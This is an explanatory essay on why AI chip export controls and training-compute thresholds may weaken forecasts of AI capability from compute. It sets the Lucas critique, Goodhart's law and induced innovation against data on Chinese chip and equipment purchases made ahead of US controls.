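# The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and induced innovation as explanations of why regulated compute stops predicting AI capability

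## Forecasting AI capability from compute, and the rules that now apply to compute

Forecasters often predict what an AI system will be able to do from its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They rely on a statistical link called the compute-capability relationship. Across hundreds of language models, those with more training compute tend to score higher on tests. Since 2022 governments have also regulated compute. The United States applies export controls to AI chips, so sellers need a licence to ship them to China and may not get one. The European Union and several American states apply compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a model's developer takes on legal duties.

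Regulation makes it harder to forecast AI capability from compute. Suppose a developer subject to these rules releases a model that scores well above what a forecaster would expect from its reported compute. There are three possible explanations, each with its own literature. The first is the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy fail under another because people change their decisions when they expect different rules. On this explanation, the developer saw the restrictions coming and, for instance, bought its chips early. The second is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. On this explanation, the developer has reduced the compute it reports without reducing the compute it uses. The third is induced innovation, in which scarcity of an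 input leads firms to invent ways of using less of it. On this explanation, the developer has learned to get more out of each operation.

Discussions of AI policy often treat stockpiling, misleading compute figures and better training methods as the same thing, although they lead to different forecasts. A stockpile runs out. A misleading figure doesn't change the relationship between real compute and capability. A better training method remains available after the shortage ends, and other developers may copy it.

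### Compute, efficiency and the basic equation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small quantities. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

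Researchers usually have to estimate a model's total training compute. They commonly multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure calculates the correction. This gives roughly 8 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Such estimates normally cover only the final training run, not experiments or later fine-tuning.

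Two models trained with the same compute can differ considerably in capability because one developer has better algorithms, cleaner data or more careful engineering. Compute efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. If a model is three times as compute-efficient as a reference model, training it with 10²⁴ FLOP gives the same effective compute as training the reference model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

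Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put numbers on these ideas. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's training compute to its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. In simplified notation their equation is:

**log-odds of the score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*) + *E***

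The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the proportion of right answers divided by the proportion of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Log-odds are suitable because a score cannot pass 100 per cent, so a given increase in compute adds fewer percentage points near the top of the scale. *C* is training compute in FLOP, and log₁₀(*C*) rises by one whenever compute rises tenfold. The constant *a* sets the height of the line for the reference group, the models that small developers released in the first year of the data. The slope *b* is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute at unchanged efficiency, and is estimated at 0.79. *E* is the efficiency term, also in log-odds. It has three parts in the original regression: one for the period of release, one for the developer, and a remainder specific to each model.

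A gain of 0.79 in log-odds multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, so ten times the compute would raise a model's accuracy from 20 per cent to about 36, from 50 to about 69, or from 90 to about 95.

Because *E* and *b* · log₁₀(*C*) simply add up, a forecaster can restate any gain in efficiency as extra compute:

**effective compute = *C* × 10^(*E*/*b*)**

Models from the last nine months of the data scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models from the first year, after adjusting for compute and developer. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives about 0.88, and 10 to the power 0.88 is about 7.5, so developers in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the later models.

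The slope is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.19 and a conventional 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers and split the models by size, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger. The difference matters because anyone converting a surprise into an efficiency gain divides by the slope, *b*. A model that beats its prediction by 0.79 log-odds looks ten times as efficient with a slope of 0.79, about five times with a slope of 1.10, and nearly fifty times with a slope of 0.47. Chip controls and thresholds mainly affect large models, where the flatter slope applies.

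The sample includes some large proprietary models for which only rough outside estimates of parameters and training data were available, although the main pattern held without them. It excludes reasoning models, which now lead the field and work through many intermediate steps before they answer, because nobody had recorded the compute those steps use. The value 0.79 can therefore illustrate how large each mechanism's effect might be, but it would be unwise to use it directly to forecast next year's systems.

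Even so, the results give forecasters good reason to start from compute, which accounts for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best-performing models. After adjustment for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency within one developer's range gets 41 times as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th. If that spread is roughly symmetrical, about one model in ten is at least six times as efficient as its developer's median model. A single model that performs as if it had used three times its reported compute may therefore not need regulation to explain it.

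### US controls on chips for China

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2023, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the range of chips that needed a licence. The data that Mertens and colleagues used begin in the same quarter as the first rule, so their slope comes entirely from a period with controls in place, with no earlier data for comparison.

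Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had also halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit the export limits, in April 2025. It let them resume about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. That decision followed Trump's October summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *What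 to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for export applications covering the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Under the new policy, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States, exports may not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

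Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China under this system in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and that its forecast for the next quarter included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

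Two days later another rule took effect, covering computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporting advanced chips anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster note that data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that the rule also formally removes most of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

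At the start of December 2026, US law allows Chinese companies to receive H200 chips under licence, but Nvidia has stopped sending them. A forecaster who estimates Chinese developers' compute from the rules will therefore overestimate it. Counting only the chips inside China gives an underestimate, because developers also train models on rented machines abroad. Both errors affect *C* in the equation, before efficiency is considered.

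### Training-compute thresholds

Chip controls limit how much compute a developer can obtain, while thresholds impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount. Legislators worry about dangerous capability, which is hard to establish before a model exists, so they use training compute as a proxy. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists the advantages: developers can estimate compute before training starts, inspectors can verify it afterwards, and the cost of large training runs keeps universities and small companies out of scope. The article recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update the number.

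The first such threshold to take effect was in the United States, where President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published its alert *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

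The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in June 2024, set a lower figure. A general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission may change the figure as technology develops.

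In the United States, the states have filled the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register with the state by then. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and reports that a similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. All three state laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards,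 if any are created, so companies have reason to expect the rules to change again.

As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. If efficiency rose 7.5-fold, as estimated, a developer in late 2024 could match an early-2023 model of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only a little above the European threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites somewhat slower estimates, in which better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Much of this improvement would presumably have happened without any regulation, and a forecaster has to subtract that baseline trend before crediting a rule with an effect on *E*.

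### Where each mechanism enters the equation

Expectations about rules change compute, *C*, because a company that foresees a control or a threshold adjusts how much compute it buys, when it buys it, and whether it uses it for training. Gaming makes the recorded value of *C* differ from the true value, so a forecaster who uses the recorded value mistakes the unrecorded compute for efficiency. Induced innovation raises efficiency, *E*, itself above its baseline trend.

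All three explanations can produce the same forecasting error. If the equation predicts a score of 50 per cent for a model that actually scores 59, the gap is about 0.38 log-odds, as much as tripling the compute would add. The developer may have trained on three times the compute a forecaster inferred from recent chip sales, because it had stocked up on chips before the controls began. It may have reported only a third of the compute it used. Or its engineers may have tripled what they get from each operation. A forecaster can't tell which of these happened from that one score, and needs evidence about the developer's purchases, how it counted its compute, and its training methods.

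## The Lucas critique and decisions based on expected rules

In the early 1970s, economists who advised governments relied on large statistical models of the economy. They estimated from past data how much households spend out of their income, how much firms invest at a given tax rate, and how prices move with unemployment. To evaluate a proposed policy, they put the new tax rate or interest rate into the same equations and calculated the result. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this procedure could not, even in principle, show what a new policy would do.

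The numbers in such equations, called parameters, summarise decision rules, which describe what a household or firm does in given circumstances. A sensible decision rule depends on what the household or firm expects, and a new policy changes what it should expect. The parameters therefore shift when the policy does, although the adviser needs them to stay the same. Better data would not solve the problem, because even if economists had measured the old parameters correctly, as Lucas was willing to suppose, the correct parameters under the new policy would be different. For the same reason, a model can forecast well for years under one policy and be no use for comparing that policy with another.

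Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, reduce the argument to three short equations. Firms respond to the policy they expect next year, and next year's policy partly resembles this year's. A forecaster who compares firms' behaviour with this year's policy therefore measures a product of two things:

**measured response = response to expected policy × persistence of policy**

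Suppose a firm buys ten machines for every percentage point of subsidy it expects next year, and that on average 90 per cent of a subsidy survives from one year to the next. The forecaster will find that the firm buys nine machines per point of current subsidy. If a new government makes subsidies short-lived, so that only 20 per cent survives, that figure drops to two. The firm still buys ten machines per point of subsidy it expects, so this relationship is structural, meaning that it stays the same when policy changes. The relationship between purchases and the current subsidy was not structural, even though it fitted the data well, because it depended on how much of a subsidy usually survived.

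Ljungqvist's *Lucas Critique* (2018) presents the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high, as the classic case. Some economists took it to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. When all prices rise faster than sellers expected, they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. If the government permanently raises inflation, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal. American inflation reached 12 per cent in December 1974 and unemployment peaked at 9 per cent soon afterwards, according to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015).

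### The investment tax credit

Lucas used an investment tax credit, through which the government pays part of the cost of new equipment, to show how large the error could be. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that companies saw every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to fight a recession needs companies to see the credit as temporary, so that they have a reason to buy sooner.

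In Lucas's example, the credit is either on or off. Firms know the probability *q* that it will be on next year if it is off now, and the probability *p* that it will stay on if it is on now. The number of machines a firm wants depends on the cost of using one for a year, which is the purchase price after the credit, plus a year's interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. Lucas set the interest rate (strictly, the cost of capital) at *r* = 0.14 and annual depreciation at *δ* = 0.15.

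Most of the difference comes from the machine's value at the end of the year. A firm that wants a machine next year can buy one new or used, so the price of a used machine will depend on whether buyers of new machines get the credit then.

Suppose a machine is priced at $100 and the credit is 10 per cent. If there is no credit and none is expected, the firm pays $100, or $114 with interest, and a year later has a machine worth $85, so a year's use costs $29. With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90, or $102.60 with interest, but the used machine is worth only $76.50 because everyone else can buy at a discount too. A year's use costs $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit is certain to end within the year, the firm again pays $102.60 with interest, but its used machine is worth $85 because next year's buyers will pay full price. A year's use costs $17.60.

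Expectations also matter while the credit is off. A machine bought at full price today will lose value if buyers get a discount next year. Firms therefore have a reason to wait, which makes the jump in purchases larger when the credit arrives.

| What firms expect of the credit | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Cost of a year's use, credit on | Difference | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
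| Almost never offered, but permanent once it is (*q* = 0, *p* = 1) | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one (*q* = 0.2, *p* = 0) | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years (*q* = 1, *p* = 0) | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

The demand for machines in the example falls in a straight line as their cost rises, so the effect on investment is proportional to the difference in cost. The size of the credit and the tax on profits cancel out, which leaves a general formula for how much more a credit does than a permanent one would:

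**ratio = [1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*)] / (*r* + *δ*)**

When the credit alternates every year, this becomes (2 + *r* − *δ*)/(*r* + *δ*), or 1.99/0.29, which Lucas gives as about 7. He considered the ratio of 4.5 more realistic. The machines, interest rate and method of production are the same in every row of the table, and only the expectations differ.

The exact ratios depend on simplifications, such as the assumption that firms reach the stock of machines they want within one year. Lucas thought a more realistic delay would lower the 4.5 somewhat, though the effect of a temporary credit would probably still be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied. The ratios also do not measure the effect of the actual American credit of 1962. Measuring that would require knowing what rule companies thought the government was following, which might be impossible to establish because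 the credit was so new.

### An illustrative example: buying a chip before a possible ban

A company that can buy AI chips legally today but may not be able to next year is in much the same position as a firm with a temporary tax credit. The following figures are invented for illustration.

A company will need one more chip a year from now. If it buys the chip today, it loses 0.3 of the purchase price, because the purchase ties up money and because newer chips will have made this one less valuable by the time the company needs it. If it waits and the government bans the sale in the meantime, the company has to do without. It then loses 1.5 times the price through delayed training and lost business. Let *P* be the probability of a ban within the year:

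**cost of buying early = 0.3**

**average cost of waiting = 1.5 × *P***

Buying early is cheaper when *P* is greater than 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. At a probability of 0.1, waiting costs 0.15 on average, so the company waits. If officials then hint at new controls and the company raises its estimate to 0.3, waiting costs 0.45 on average, so the company buys at once, even though the law has not changed and may never change.

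Companies differ in how much they would lose from a ban. One that would lose three times the price of the chip should buy early once the probability of a ban passes 0.1, while one that would lose half the price should wait until it passes 0.6. A company that can rent equivalent computing abroad for little extra may never need to buy early. Purchases across the industry should therefore rise gradually as a ban looks more likely.

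Suppose a group of companies that normally buys 100,000 chips a year brings forward all of next year's purchases, so that it buys 200,000 this year and none next year. A forecaster who projects this year's sales forward will expect far too much compute. If the ban takes effect at the start of next year, a forecaster who assumes that it cuts off new compute immediately will expect too little, because the companies already have next year's chips in their data centres.

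Compute thresholds can affect timing in a similar way. A developer that expects a threshold to exempt existing models has a reason to finish a large training run before the law takes effect. If it expects the legislature to repeal or raise the threshold, it has a reason to delay.

In the tax credit example, firms change how many machines they buy and when, but the amount each machine can produce stays the same. The closest equivalent in AI forecasting is the step before the compute-capability equation, where a forecaster infers a developer's compute from chip sales, past growth or the rules in force. Those links depend on companies' decisions, so a change in expectations can break them. The slope *b*, the gain in test performance from ten times the compute, should be more stable because it mostly reflects how training works. It could still change, since developers who expect compute to be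 scarce might reserve their largest runs for their best-tested methods, which would make the measured slope steeper.

### A narrow reading and a broad one

Economists had worried about unstable relationships long before 1976. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace the problem to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who used the word "autonomy" for the extent to which a relationship survives changes elsewhere in the economy. Lucas wrote that earlier economists had at least implied nearly everything in his essay.

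This history has left the term "Lucas critique" with two meanings. Read narrowly, it applies when people change their decisions because they expect different rules. Read broadly, it applies to any statistical relationship that shifts when policy changes, whatever the reason. The broad meaning would cover early buying, misreported compute and better training methods, so using it would not identify which of them caused the shift.

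Lucas's text supports the narrow reading. He attributes part of the drift in economic models' parameters to people adapting their decisions as conditions change, but he adds in his ninth footnote that not all drift comes from this source, and gives technological change as an example. He thought that its effects on production were probably well described by a random walk, a series in which each step is independent of the steps before it. An improvement in AI training methods is technological change of this kind, because it changes what a developer gets from its chips regardless of what the developer expects the government to do. However, a random walk cannot represent induced innovation, because its steps don't depend on how scarce anything is.

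Expected rules can still induce innovation. While chips are plentiful, a company that expects a ban may start researching training methods that need less compute. If the research succeeds, the company keeps the gain in compute efficiency even if the ban never comes.

### Evidence on the size of the effect

The main objection to the critique is that researchers have often looked for its effects and found little. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that the builders of the models under attack, including Lawrence Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein, questioned from the start whether changed expectations explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) later collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique.

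Much of the evidence against the Lucas critique comes from tests of super-exogeneity. A policy variable is super-exogenous for an equation if the equation's parameters stay the same when policymakers change how they set that variable. For example, a researcher might establish that a central bank has changed how it sets interest rates, then check whether an equation for how much money people hold has also changed. If the equation has stayed stable, there is no evidence that the critique applies to it. Ericsson and Irons reported this result for the demand for money in the United Kingdom.

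Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared two kinds of model on American data from 1966 to 1997. The critique implies that models which include people's expectations should be more stable when policy changes than models that predict inflation and output only from past values. Estrella and Fuhrer found the opposite when they split the data at known changes in monetary policy, such as the Federal Reserve's new operating procedures of October 1979. The models with expectations changed significantly, but the model that used only past values showed no significant change at any of the dates. A search for a break at an unknown date did find moderate evidence that the model using only past values was unstable in 1983. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that the effect of policy changes on behaviour "does not seem very large", but warned that a model which has survived past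 changes in policy may not survive a new kind.

These results suggest that adding expectations to a model will not necessarily improve its forecasts. Glasner (2015) argues for a similar view in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*. He accepts the original warning but objects that Lucas's followers used it to dismiss every kind of model except their own, which he considers just as vulnerable.

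Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why the effect is so hard to find. He simulated economies in which people form expectations about policy, so the critique was true by construction. Halfway through each simulation, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own. He then applied a standard stability test to equations that used only past values, with 5,000 simulated samples for each combination of economy and policy. Such a test gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, and after the policy change it signalled a break in a median of 6 per cent of samples. The parameters had barely moved, and Rudebusch concluded that the effect really was small. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the test detected the change more often,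 but never in more than half of samples.

Other economists blame the tests, which may have too little statistical power to detect a change that has really happened. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy in which the critique had a substantial effect, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. According to Mollick's encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique*, the test failed even though the simulation gave it the best possible conditions. Rudebusch objects that models like Lindé's reproduce the movements of real economies poorly.

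Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a more specific weakness in the usual tests, which assume that the random errors around an equation's predictions stay the same size. A new policy can change the size of those errors as well as the equation's parameters. In their simulations, a standard test detected a real shift in the equations for output and inflation no more than 10 per cent of the time. Once they corrected for the changing errors, it did so about five times as often. The correction made less difference when they simulated a milder change in policy. It also overturned earlier findings of stability in American data from around 1980.

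An abrupt change in policy should be easier to study. *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested along the global financial crisis* (Karimova, Simsek and Orhan, 2020) used American data from 1990 to 2015, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's large asset purchases after the 2008 financial crisis. The test rejected super-exogeneity for money demand, which supports the critique.

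Economists still dispute the size of the effect in macroeconomics, but there are reasons to expect a larger one in the market for AI chips. Rudebusch points out that a relationship can look stable because the change in policy was small or because behaviour depends only weakly on policy. Neither condition is likely to hold when a government bans the sale of a company's most important input. The buyers are also few and large, and have the resources to follow policy closely.

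A statistical test for a break in the relationship between compute and capability would still be weak. American chip policy has changed so often that there is little data from any one set of rules, and Mertens and colleagues had no data from before the first controls. Records of when companies ordered and received chips are probably more informative.

### What the mechanism predicts

If companies are responding to expected rules, their purchases should change when their expectations do. This may happen when the rules are announced, or earlier, if a rumour or leaked draft makes them seem more likely. Lucas gives the example of an income tax surcharge that the government describes as temporary. People expect their income to recover, so they cut their spending by less than usual, and the share of after-tax income they spend rises immediately. A forecaster who assumes that behaviour always adjusts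 slowly will miss such changes.

The response should also depend on how much the news changes expectations. Marcellino and Salmon object that if firms were as rational as Lucas assumes, they would have allowed for possible policy changes from the beginning and would not need new decision rules when one came. In the chip example, a company that has always put the probability of a ban at 0.3 has already bought early, because its decision rule is to do so whenever the probability exceeds 0.2. Announcing the ban does not change that rule and gives the company little reason to buy more, so a long-expected ban may produce no visible rush. A forecast that links purchases only to the regulations in force can still fail, because the probability of a ban can change while the regulations stay the same.

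Purchases should fall when companies stop expecting a ban. Suppose the companies that bought 200,000 chips in one year learn early in the next that there will be no ban. They should buy few or none that year while they use up their stock, then return to about 100,000 the year after. If the ban does arrive, they also buy none in the second year, so sales that year look the same in both cases, but they cannot resume buying in the third.

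The direction and timing of these movements are easier to predict than their size. Lucas argued that economists can forecast how people will respond to a policy only when both groups understand it in a similar way. There is some hope of this when a government changes its rules after open discussion. If it instead makes a series of improvised decisions, people learn what the policy is only gradually, and economists cannot predict how they will respond. US chip policy has often looked improvised. After H20 sales stopped and resumed in 2025, two companies could reasonably have disagreed about what the rules would be the following year.

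Early buying does not by itself make training more efficient, so the equation should still predict about how well a developer's models score if the forecaster knows how much compute the developer used. The company can also keep using the chips after the fears that led it to buy them have passed, so its compute can stay above trend for some time after its orders have fallen.

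## Buying chips and equipment ahead of export controls

Before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in 2022, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of the chips. The fund used machine learning to trade shares, so it had a use for them whether or not it expected export controls. The purchase looks like stockpiling in hindsight because High-Flyer later founded the AI developer DeepSeek.

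High-Flyer's motive doesn't change how much compute it owned, but it matters for predicting what happens before the next rule. A company that bought early because it feared a ban will probably do so again when another ban looks likely, while one that bought because it needed the chips may not. Early buying alone therefore doesn't show that the Lucas critique applies. Better evidence would be a request for delivery by a certain date, an order too large for the buyer to use at once, or a statement of its reasons for buying.

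### Orders for Nvidia's China chips in 2023 and 2025

In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of chips on order from Nvidia. According to Data Center Dynamics, about $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. The A800 was a version of the A100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 rules. The companies reportedly wanted to stockpile A800s because they feared the Biden administration would ban them too.

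Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (Inquirer Technology, 2023) notes that the companies also needed chips to build generative AI systems. The delivery dates fit Nvidia's account fairly well, since an order for 2024 gives little protection against a ban in 2023, but Nvidia may have had no more chips to sell in 2023.

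The US government did ban the A800 that October. Nvidia tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rules were due to start in mid-November, but learned that the rules applied immediately, according to Fortune (2023). By then, Chinese companies' orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion. A forecaster who had counted the August orders as future compute could have been wrong about four-fifths of them.

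The rush for Nvidia's next China chip, the H20, was larger. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a potential US ban. That was nearly as much as Nvidia had sold in China and Hong Kong in its entire previous financial year, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* puts at $17.1 billion. KrASIA, citing people who spoke to Nikkei Asia, describes a request of similar size from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which asked Nvidia for around a million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May.

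The deadline and the quantity make this better evidence of anticipation than the 2023 orders, but companies also had reasons to buy besides fear of a ban. DeepSeek's low-cost models had become very popular early that year, and companies needed chips to run them. Reuters had given this demand as the cause of a surge in H20 orders in February, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. H3C, one of China's main server makers, had also warned of possible shortages, so some buyers may have hurried to order before others did.

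How much of the $16 billion was anticipation depends on what the companies would have ordered without fear of a ban. If demand for DeepSeek's models would have doubled orders anyway from the usual $4.3 billion a quarter, anticipation and worries about shortages explain about $7.5 billion, or only about $3 billion if orders would have tripled. These figures are rough because they compare new orders with past sales.

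The buyers correctly expected a restriction but misjudged its date. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia estimated that the requirement would cost it $5.5 billion, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. By then Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth of the more than $12 billion in rush orders, according to one of KrASIA's sources. At $12 billion for a million chips, each H20 cost about $12,000. If "several billion" meant $4 billion, the companies received about 330,000 H20s, a third of the year's supply they had asked for.

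### Chipmaking equipment

Customs data allow a more systematic test than reports of individual orders. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers 32 product codes, of which 17 are for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and other finished products, and two for wafers and related materials.

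US controls on these products came in four rounds between June 2020 and November 2023, and only the last two, from October 2022, covered equipment. Bonnet and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in trade affected by a policy with the change in similar, unaffected trade. Suppose Japan sells more of a controlled type of machine to China. The increase counts as an effect of the controls only if it remains after allowing for changes in Japan's sales of the same machine to other countries and of uncontrolled products to China. A "staggered" version of the design accounts for the controls' different start dates.

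The study found that US chip exports to China fell by about 21 per cent, although the estimate was only marginally significant. The other countries' exports of controlled types of equipment rose by 66.2 per cent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports to China fell by 38 per cent, which the study attributes to its close ties with the American chip industry.

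The 21 per cent fall does not measure how much AI compute China lost, because it covers many kinds of chip and American customs data omit chips shipped to China directly from factories in other countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, for example, according to Reuters. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by about 26 per cent.

Bonnet and colleagues give three reasons why Chinese companies reportedly hurried to buy European and Japanese equipment in 2023. The United States had restricted exports of its own machines, its rules also covered some foreign machines that contained American technology, and buyers expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce controls under American pressure. Only the last reason is anticipation in Lucas's sense, and they do not estimate how much of the buying it explains.

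American equipment exports rose by an estimated 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about −5 to +49. They should have fallen if Chinese factories had only replaced American machines with European and Japanese ones. China's equipment imports from all countries nearly doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier. Chinese companies therefore appear to have bought more machines as well as changing where they bought them. However, the product codes are broad, so American companies may have lost sales of restricted machines while selling more unrestricted ones under the same code.

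Purchases of machines can also rise for reasons other than anticipation of export controls. The Chinese government had been financing new chip factories for years, including $28 billion for the second phase of a national fund that began in 2019. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of related products, the coefficient fell from 0.508 to 0.313, which lowers the estimated rise from 66 per cent to about 37 per cent. Even the lower figure could include both anticipation and ordinary switching.

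The timing is also ambiguous. Equipment exports to China did not rise before the American controls of October 2022, rose slightly at first afterwards, and increased strongly only from about June 2023. They then stayed high, which looks more like a lasting change of suppliers than a rush to beat a deadline, since such a rush usually ends in a slump. But the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls during 2023, so some of the increase came when buyers had good reason to hurry. These buyers mostly feared the Dutch and Japanese rules, so the lack of a rise before the American controls is weak evidence against buying ahead of controls.

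Exports rose by 74 per cent after the November 2023 controls, compared with 28 per cent after those of October 2022. Bonnet and colleagues think the difference was partly because the later rules were broader and partly because Chinese companies feared more would follow. On this evidence, anticipation could account for most of the 66 per cent or very little of it. Records of what factories did with the machines would help narrow this range, because a company that buys equipment it has no room to install probably fears losing access to it, while one that installs each machine on arrival may just be expanding.

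### What buyers did when the United States relaxed its rules

When a government lifts a ban, buyers who expect the permission to be short-lived have a reason to buy at once, like a firm offered a temporary tax credit. But the same expectation can also discourage them. A company that builds its services around American chips has to adapt its software to them and will need more of them later, so it may prefer a less powerful Chinese chip that the US government cannot cut off.

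In 2026 the second concern seems to have influenced the Chinese government more than Chinese companies. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports because it did not want to rely more on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for running models. By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

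Judging by prices, the companies themselves wanted far more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If companies had been avoiding the chip for fear of losing access later, its price should have fallen.

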